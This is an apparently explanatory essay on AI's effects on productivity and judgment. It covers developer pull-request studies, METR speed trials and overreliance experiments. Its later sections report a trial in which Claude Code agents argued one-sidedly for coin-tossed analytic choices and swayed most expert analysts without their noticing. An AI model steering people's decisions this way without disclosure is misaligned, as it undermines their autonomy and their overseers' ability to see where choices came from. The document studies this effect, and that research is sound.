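In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed his engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the starting level.

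AI probably didn't cause all of that, because the raw figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. It combines a small jump when a developer started using AI with a larger gain that grew with use. Busy developers also use AI more, so AI may not have caused all of that larger gain.

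The estimated effect depends a good deal on the method. The team's baseline model put the average effect of adoption at about 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted put it at about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

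Two measures of quality looked reassuring, but both are weak evidence of value. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat.

A merge shows that a change passed the company's checks, but those checks had changed. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Similarly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people close most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects without explicit review. A merge is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a colleague looked at the code.

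A reversal shows that somebody noticed a problem and chose to undo the change. Reversal rates miss faults that nobody has found yet, and developers have little reason to reverse a feature merely because no customer wanted it. Stable merge and reversal rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim for them, but they don't show whether the company got twice as much of anything it cared about.

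Targets make this harder to judge. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, most obviously because people can cheat. A developer could, for example, split one piece of work into five pull requests. A study by He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Some of those bug fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, but the data can't show whether they did.

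But a target can displace the aim behind it even if everyone is honest. A developer with a free hour can finish another pull request, which counts towards the goal, or read a colleague's code closely, which doesn't. At this company, the median reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This could happen without anyone deciding that careful review mattered less. It isn't a clear case of goal distortion, because management set the target. AI contributed by making the counted work much faster, while careful reading took as long as before.

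### Expected, perceived and measured speed

Developers may also be wrong about whether they are working faster. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

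That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

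METR thinks the true gain is probably larger and considers its own data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI but twenty by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

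The slowdown may well have disappeared, but the first trial still gives good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people answered ten times or more on at least two measures of value, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had both overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

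### Work that people would otherwise have left undone

One of the best arguments for faster work is that people use AI to do things they had been putting off or could never have done without it. Those tasks might be closest to what they wanted, but comparing how long the same task takes with and without AI leaves them out.

Some evidence suggests that people take on such work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose by about 86% among managers who adopted AI, compared with 27% to 42% among most grades of engineer. The estimate covers only 42 managers, but it fits the idea that AI lets people who had written little code contribute again. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI raised developers' quarterly contributions by 3.6%, but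 their evidence suggests that AI users may move more readily into new areas of software.

Anthropic reports larger changes among its own staff. According to Business Today, the company says that its managers' commits have doubled, other staff outside engineering now write code too, its lawyers process more contracts and its salespeople close more deals. Closed deals are much closer to what a firm wants than commits are. But these are Anthropic's own figures about its own product, and rising demand for that product could also explain the extra deals and contracts. According to the same account, AI also creates new work, with setting up, directing and supervising it taking up 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. Studies of expert analysis show that this division of labour also affects who makes the decisions.

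The time saved on new work is a poor measure of that work's value. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who has eight hours and two kinds of task. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and she does four of each. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, so she does four documents and eight pull requests in the same eight hours.

The work she used to do in an eight-hour day would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The work she now does in a day would once have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. The gain in value should fall between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, for example, it rises by 41%. The gap between the measures widens as the speed-up grows. If AI instead cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks.

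The highest figure overstates her gain because she wouldn't have spent twelve hours on that mix of work before. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about estimates of engineers' time savings, since without AI they would have built less or something different. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand, when a simple chart would have been enough. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) therefore warns that doing tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times the value.

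This reasoning assumes that people choose their tasks to get the most value and that they know how much AI helps with each one. METR's first trial casts doubt on the second assumption. Someone who wrongly believes that AI saves time on a certain kind of work may do more of it and end up with less value than before. METR acknowledges that the ordering of the three figures may not hold when people have mistaken beliefs like this.

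Estimating time saved also works better for tasks that were too slow than for tasks that were impossible. If a biologist who can't program uses an agent to analyse her own data, there is no limit to the time she would have needed alone, so the estimate has no upper bound. The hours saved also don't show whether the analysis is the whole point of her project or a distraction from it. Whether she learns to program along the way is a separate question.

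The gains may still be large. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because code is only part of the job. He still calculates that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption because AI code can be wordy, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

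### What helps a scientist may not help science

Social science research shows a similar loss between early output and later stages. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), regular users of coding agents reported starting about 10% more empirical projects over six months than others in the same discipline and career stage. They also reported posting about 75% more working papers, which are drafts shared before a journal accepts them, but no clear increase in journal submissions. Agents may be less useful in the final stages of a paper, or the papers may not have had time to reach submission.

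These figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to its own product. The company says the differences shouldn't be read as causal, since productive researchers may have been the first to adopt agents. Seventy percent of respondents were more optimistic about AI's effect on researchers' output of publishable papers than about its effect on social science overall.

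*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) suggests why the two answers might differ. It analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI, so its findings cover much more than chat assistants. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But scientists collectively studied a narrower range of topics, as AI-assisted work moved towards the areas with the most data. This work also prompted less follow-on engagement among scientists.

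What helps a scientist's career can differ from what her field needs. She may want papers, citations and a permanent job, and a topic with plenty of data helps her get all three, but her field also needs people to study topics where data are scarce. If scientists each choose the topic that is sensible for them, some questions may go unasked even though each of them is better off. Safe topics had long been better for careers before AI, but AI may increase that advantage.

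Selection could explain much of the individual advantage in the *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues. Well-funded, ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. At the software company, early adopters were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they had used any AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have overstated AI's effect.

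Selection could also explain some of the narrowing. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists in those areas have more reason to use it. AI papers would then cluster there even if no scientist had changed topic. But if AI helps scientists in those areas publish faster and attract more students and money, science as a whole still shifts towards those areas.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how researchers use it. Work that adapts AI to the needs of a field does well on both measures. This is compatible with the narrowing, because individual papers can be novel while science as a whole covers less ground. For example, twenty teams could each publish something new about protein structure while nobody studies soil fungi. This evidence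 is also correlational, and publication records can't capture most everyday use of assistants.

Publication records also can't show whether a scientist who changed topic is still pursuing her own goals. Someone who switches from studying soil fungi to proteins may have found a question she prefers, or she may have drifted towards whatever her tools handled well and may regret it in ten years. Anthropic's randomised experiment with Claude Code should show more clearly whether agents raise a researcher's output. If it also recorded what participants had planned to study, it could show how often access to an agent changed those plans.

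## Why do people accept AI advice that is wrong?

An AI assistant can save people time but leave them further from their goal if they accept a wrong answer from it. People in experiments often accept wrong answers, sometimes when they could have found the right one alone. The experiments in this section use questions with a correct answer so that researchers can tell which advice was wrong.

### Agreement and overreliance

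Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Useful help | Overreliance |
| Person rejects it | Wasted help | A caught error |

A high rate of agreement with an AI doesn't by itself show overreliance. Someone who always follows an AI that is right on 95 of 100 questions accepts five wrong answers. If the AI is wrong on 60 of the questions, someone who follows it only half the time could easily accept 30 wrong answers.

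Measures of agreement also combine people who changed their minds with people who already had the same answer as the AI. To separate them, researchers have to ask people for their answer before showing the advice, or compare people who saw the advice with a group that had no AI.

Following wrong advice can be reasonable. In the earlier example of 100 cases, someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would do best to side with the AI in every disagreement, even though it was wrong in ten of them. Overreliance is more worrying when people could have spotted the error, or when they follow bad advice almost as readily as good.

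People also reject AI advice that is right. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people interacted with seven artificial advisers, some better than the participant and some worse. It concludes that people use advice less well than they could. The kidney specialists in the trial described earlier lost far more by rejecting GPT-5's correct suggestions than by accepting its wrong ones. Any explanation of why people accept bad advice therefore has to account for why they do so in some settings and not in others.

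### Trust in machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated aids and to check them less as trust grows. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied it with a task that needed no expertise. In the task, 169 psychology students classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. About half also saw a recommendation from a fictional AI above each image.

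The AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples of one type, in which a particular colour led by 60 to 40. Students could classify these correctly by looking carefully, but those with the AI misclassified 2.2 of the ten on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

In a second experiment, with 199 people online, the error rate on these samples was 35% with the AI and 6% without it. Errors in the AI group also rose as the task went on. Vicente and Matute suggest that people paid less attention to the samples as they got used to the AI. They also mention tiredness, but that alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the group without AI did not get worse. Scores varied widely within the AI group, and the average probably combines people who caught nearly every error with people who caught very few.

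That experiment doesn't show whether people would have trusted a human adviser just as much. Glickman and Sharot (2024) made that comparison in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. They switched 32.7% of the time when an AI's answer disagreed with theirs and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

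People switched much less often when they disagreed with another person. Glickman and Sharot then swapped the labels for some of the 50-person groups to test whether people were responding to the answers or to the belief that a machine had produced them.

| Who really gave the answer | Switched when told it was an AI | Switched when told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Another person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

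The AI label accounted for most of the difference. People deferred to an ordinary participant's answer almost three times as often when they thought it came from an AI.

It is less clear that they were wrong to give way. The researchers had trained the AI on the answers of earlier participants, who called 53% of the sets "more sad" when the true figure was 50%. The AI exaggerated this bias and called 65% of them "more sad". But it also matched the true answer 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people whose answers it was trained on. Switching to the AI's answer a third of the time is defensible because the AI was slightly more accurate, even though it was biased. It is harder to defend switching to another participant's answer because it was falsely labelled as the AI's.

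### Fluent answers

The AIs in those experiments gave one-word verdicts, so people will follow wrong advice even when it comes without an argument. LLMs add fluent prose, which people may take as a sign of knowledge. People often sound unsure when they are guessing, but an LLM can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Experiments with 301 people found a mismatch between how reliable they thought LLM answers were and how reliable the answers actually were (UC Irvine, 2025).

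In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how an AI's answer affects people who would otherwise admit they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that an LLM would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

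The table gives the share of "I don't know" answers, counting blanks and random typing, among people whose pay did not depend on accuracy.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: people could ask a live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: people could ask for a stored answer | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: a stored answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

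The press article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three results are in the paper, but they come from different sets of people. The 44% comes from an experiment with 310 participants and is the highest starting point of the five experiments. The accuracy figures pool everyone who was not paid for accuracy. The confidence figures come from experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. These answers fell by a large amount in all five experiments, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which experiment a reporter picks.

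People got about a third as many questions right as before when the AI's answers were wrong, so some of them must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached. If they had used the AI's answers only on questions they would otherwise have left blank, their accuracy would not have dropped.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an AI's answer is fluent, people feel they need to know less before replying. They acknowledge that two other explanations fit their data. People may simply trust AI, or having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one. Researchers could test this by showing people the same wrong answers in hesitant wording. If people went back to saying "I don't know" more often, fluency would be a large part of the explanation.

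### What experiments with only wrong advice leave open

Choosing questions the AI gets wrong makes it easier to separate overreliance from reasonable delegation, which is hard in a normal mix of questions because following good advice is sensible. But the choice largely determined the accuracy result in advance, because the advice was nearly always wrong and participants had almost no correct advice to gain from. The experiments therefore can't show how often people are misled in ordinary use, whether they are better or worse off overall, or whether participants would have treated good advice differently from bad.

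Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People who stopped saying "I don't know" might well have scored higher with one of these models. No one has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually correct.

Participants also brought habits from using assistants before. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films has reasonably learned to accept its answers about them. The experiment tested this habit in the worst case, where accepting the answer is a mistake. That case matters because assistants seldom mark the questions on which they are unreliable, but it doesn't show how well the habit works otherwise.

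### Saving effort

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Following instructions that participants couldn't see, it gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short justification.

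In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

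Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. More than half of unaided answers were wrong, and many of those were presumably the same ones the chatbot gave. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, so if access made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did consult it.

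On average, access to the chatbot did no harm. If it is right on half the puzzles and wrong on the other half, people would average about 51% with it, slightly above the 46% they scored alone. They lost less from its wrong answers than they gained from its right ones, because they would have got many of the puzzles wrong anyway.

It is also doubtful that the experiments measured surrender, because they recorded people's answers but couldn't record how much thought went into them. Someone who reads the chatbot's justification closely and finds it convincing gets the same score as someone who copies the chatbot's answer without reading the justification.

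The evidence that people accept wrong AI advice to save effort is mixed. People who enjoy demanding thought consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it. Trust in AI was a stronger predictor of following a wrong answer, with each increase of one standard deviation multiplying the odds by about 3.5. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle did not make people consult the chatbot more, although a simple effort-saving account predicts that it would. This was a weak test, because typing a question to a chatbot also takes time.

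Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives clearer evidence. They paid some people $0.20 for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones, 92% compared with 88%. So people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they did so more when they had a reason to. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed.

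Payment alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither for "I don't know". With AI available, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in experiment 2, from 11% to 16% in experiment 3 and from 7% to 14% in experiment 4. When paid, people who could choose whether to ask the AI asked it a little less often. But they still said "I don't know" at most 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people who were paid and had no AI. The team had predicted that payment would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but found no sign of this, and payment and AI mostly had separate effects.

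In experiment 3, participants saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. Those with AI answered about 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. By a rough calculation, they lost an average of 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over six questions, in a study with a base payment of £0.30. Those without AI lost about 3 cents in all, and declining every question would have avoided any loss.

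### Not knowing how often one is right

People who know how likely they are to be wrong can decide when to check. In experiment 2, people who had no AI and no payment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got about 28% of the questions right. The rating wasn't strictly a probability, but the two numbers are close, which suggests these people had a fairly good sense of how little they knew about the films. People who saw an answer from the AI judged themselves much less accurately. They rated their confidence at 75.9 and got about 10% right.

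In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people's average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy. In the third experiment, when someone rated their confidence in an answer 10 points higher, the odds that it was right were about 22% higher. It is therefore worth checking an answer that seems doubtful, but feeling sure of an answer is a poor reason to skip the check.

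People also misjudge how much an AI has affected them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. The accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and the biased one raised their estimates. The two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures, but participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. They may have noticed influence mainly when they approved of it, which would leave them little reason to correct for the rest.

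### Errors that remain without the AI

In the dots experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so any influence must have come from learning in earlier rounds. In the faces experiment, participants called 49.9% of the sets of faces "more sad" before they worked with the biased AI. While working with it, they called 56.3% sad in their own first answers, rising to 61.4% by the last block. People paired with other people showed no such drift. The AI had amplified a small human bias, which new people then picked up. The same kind of learning can also help, since people became more accurate when the algorithm was accurate.

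In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people who had worked with the AI misclassified 18% of the problem samples when they later worked alone, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In a third experiment, with 197 people, half worked with the AI first and half worked alone first.

| Order | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
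| Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

Doing the task unaided first did not protect people from the bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who had just classified these samples almost perfectly made as many errors once they received the AI's advice as those who had started with it. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough protection either, since 81% of participants in this experiment said they had noticed some.

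The errors may have lasted because people were slow to start looking closely again, or because they had learned the AI's rule. Learning seems more likely, since the errors did not fade over the second phase. People who had worked with the AI also tended to sort new samples, with equal numbers of each colour, in the direction of its bias. But the disease was invented, and participants knew only what was in the instructions. When the AI kept marking a certain kind of sample as positive, some may have decided that it was right and the instructions were incomplete. A radiologist with years of practice would have more knowledge to check the AI's advice against. The unaided phase also came directly after the assisted one, so Vicente and Matute's data do not show the long-term influence they claim.

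### Explanations, first answers and forced thought

Having the AI explain its advice can make wrong advice more convincing, as the earlier comparison of studies with and without feedback suggested. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about defences against manipulative chatbots, cites a set of five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This fits the idea that people save effort where they can. A completed sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, so showing the full grid helps. But readers can't check a paragraph about why the team in a film wears red without watching the film.

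Some designs make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* reports that people were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the analysis was split into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the advice, but the results so far are not encouraging. Everyone in the faces experiment answered first, and they still switched in a third of disagreements. Many of the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues also gave up a correct first answer. The kidney specialists, by contrast, kept most of their wrong first answers. Answering first may make some people more stubborn without making them better at telling which advice to take. However, these studies can't isolate the effect of answering first, because everyone in them did so.

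Asking users for their own judgement before showing them AI advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Delaying the advice is another. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. The standard reference is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing reduced overreliance in that experiment more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

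Outside the laboratory, people can choose another tool, so a company that adds an irritating step may lose users to one that doesn't, even if the step improves their answers.

The benefit doesn't appear everywhere either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three different forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thought, and these people may need the most help. The evidence in favour of forcing comes mainly from single decisions, and *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of it as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations. A pause before every reply in an hour-long chat would also be harder to tolerate than a pause before one recommendation.

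Forcing people to think also helps only if they can work out the answer by thinking. It could work for the tissue samples, where the colours were on the screen, and for the bat-and-ball problem. But someone who has never seen the film can't work out the colour of the uniform. Their best answer is "I don't know", so a tool for such questions would do better to make that answer easy to give.

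## When several answers are defensible, does the expert or the agent choose?

Many decisions that experts make at work are judgement calls, in which several options are defensible and the choice depends on the values and experience of whoever makes it. Unlike the decisions in the experiments on bad advice, these have no right answer, so they should be judged by whether they reflect the aims of the person who is supposed to be making them.

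Suppose a farming cooperative wants to know whether an advisory programme has made its members' farms more productive. An analyst could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. If the advice led farmers to buy more fertiliser, harvests might rise by 6% and costs by 5%. Productivity would then rise by 6% per hectare but only about 1% per unit of cost. If the cooperative will expand the programme only for a gain of at least 3%, the choice of measure determines whether it expands. Someone worried about the food supply might reasonably measure the harvest per hectare, and someone worried about farmers' debts might measure it per unit of cost.

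Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts keep decisions like this for themselves when they hand the coding and calculation to an agent. It describes the trial from earlier sections, which tested that assumption.

### A coin toss behind the advice

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 professionals who specialise in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended what the cooperative should do with the programme. Along the way they made four judgement calls:

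- whether to measure productivity per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences, or compare how much each group had changed;
- whether the estimate should cover all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme;
- how to weight the data.

Each time, the agent was instructed to make the best honest case for an option chosen by coin toss. It could not misrepresent the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. It was also randomly assigned a leaning on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the instructions or the leaning.

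Across the four choices, they took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. By the formula given earlier, about 72% of the choices depended on the coin. According to Obozrevatel, the match rate ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. A coin flip determined whether the agent disagreed, so this gap is an effect of the agent and not of second thoughts the analysts would have had anyway.

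Having a view may have partly protected the analysts who stated one early from the agent's influence. The agent's leaning changed how often they kept their original option by about 54 percentage points, compared with a 72-point effect across all choices. But analysts decided whether to state a view early, so those who did may have been more opinionated or more experienced.

### From four choices to a recommendation

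The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. If the analysts were split evenly between the two conditions, the gap amounts to four or five people. TecnoAndroid reports a p-value of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which accounts for some of the analysts' characteristics. Both come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in only one direction, and a two-tailed test would roughly double them. The trial therefore doesn't clearly show that the agent's preference changed what analysts recommended.

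This is probably because the analysts had less left to judge. By then they had an estimate of the programme's effect, and they could compare it with the task's threshold of 3% to 4% for a worthwhile gain, whatever the agent recommended.

But the agent had already influenced how they calculated the estimate. Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned leanings on the analytical choices to predict whether each analyst would recommend expanding the programme or ending it. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mainly through the measure and the method, as in the fertiliser example. The analysis was exploratory and covered 50 people, so it needs repeating, but it is a reason not to be too reassured by the smaller effect at the final step.

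### Persuaded, or going along?

The agent may have persuaded the analysts fairly, by giving honest reasons for a defensible option. Several results fit this explanation. Of the analysts whose stated view the agent opposed, 40% kept their view. Analysts later remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had not just clicked through the task. Mediafax also reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, though people who give in without noticing might also feel confident.

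Alternatively, the analysts may have deferred, taking an option mainly because the agent recommended it and nothing seemed wrong with it. As specialists, they presumably knew good arguments for both sides of most of these choices. If they had weighed those arguments carefully, more of them would probably have chosen the option the agent didn't argue for. Deferring can still be sensible when an analyst has no preference between two methods, because little is lost by accepting a suggestion. It is harder to justify for analysts who had just stated a preference, although some may have held it only loosely.

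The analysts' own explanations don't settle the question. When researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. But an analyst who was persuaded by an argument would also repeat it, and some of the arguments are probably in textbooks too. People asked to justify a choice also usually give reasons without saying where they heard them. Still, a manager or reviewer who reads the explanations would seldom learn that an agent had influenced the choice.

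Deference would be clearer if an analyst recommended a policy that went against their own estimate because the agent favoured it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated that the agent's leaning raised the share of such recommendations by 23 percentage points, but with a p-value of 0.110, the result is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

The analysts' sense of ownership also did not show which of them had made up their own minds. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced analysts who considered the final recommendation mainly their own about as much as those who credited the agent with the leading role.

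The most plausible account is a mixture, in which analysts heard a reasonable case for one option and didn't look hard for the case against it. The agent had to be honest, but its task was to argue for one side. An experiment could separate the two readings by having some agents state a preference without reasons and others argue both sides equally well. If a preference without reasons moved analysts almost as much as a one-sided argument, they were mostly deferring. Telling analysts about the coin toss and letting them choose again would test whether they endorse the result.

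Analysts need a reason to stop and think if they are deferring to the agent, but they need to hear the other side if its one-sided arguments are persuading them. In either case, the agent pushed them in an arbitrary direction, because it would have argued just as hard for the other option.

### How far the result carries

Agents could influence analysts less in everyday work than in this trial, where the researchers gave the agents strong leanings. The difference would depend on the analyst's views, the clarity of the task and the model. The cooperative was also fictional, and the analysts might have argued more with the agent if real farms had depended on the answer.

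The German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Late registration probably matters little for the effect on the four choices, because that effect is so large, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline effect on recommendations.

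A further 11 analysts did the task without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 chose to work without an agent and had less experience on average. This difference in experience, rather than the agent, could account for much of the gap in speed and errors.

Anthropic ran the trial on its own product. The finding about deference is somewhat easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company, but a single trial by a developer is not enough to rely on for a question this important. Independent researchers could repeat the trial with agents from several companies.

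### Leanings that nobody assigned

The trial's practical importance depends on whether ordinary agents favour some measures over others without a hidden instruction to do so. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) suggests that they do. In its pilot, 150 agents built on two Anthropic models, Sonnet and Opus, independently tested the same hypotheses on the same New York Stock Exchange data. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelations, while all the Opus agents chose variance ratios. The two models differed significantly on all six hypotheses.

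Choices like these can reverse a finding. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had risen 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen 4.6%. For some hypotheses, a single choice accounted for nearly all the disagreement between agents.

A model's habitual choice of method, unlike a coin toss, pushes all its users the same way. When fifty human analysts lean in different directions, their results disagree, and readers can see that the answer depends on the method. But if they all follow the same agent, their results may agree because of its habit, and the finding will look more solid than it is.

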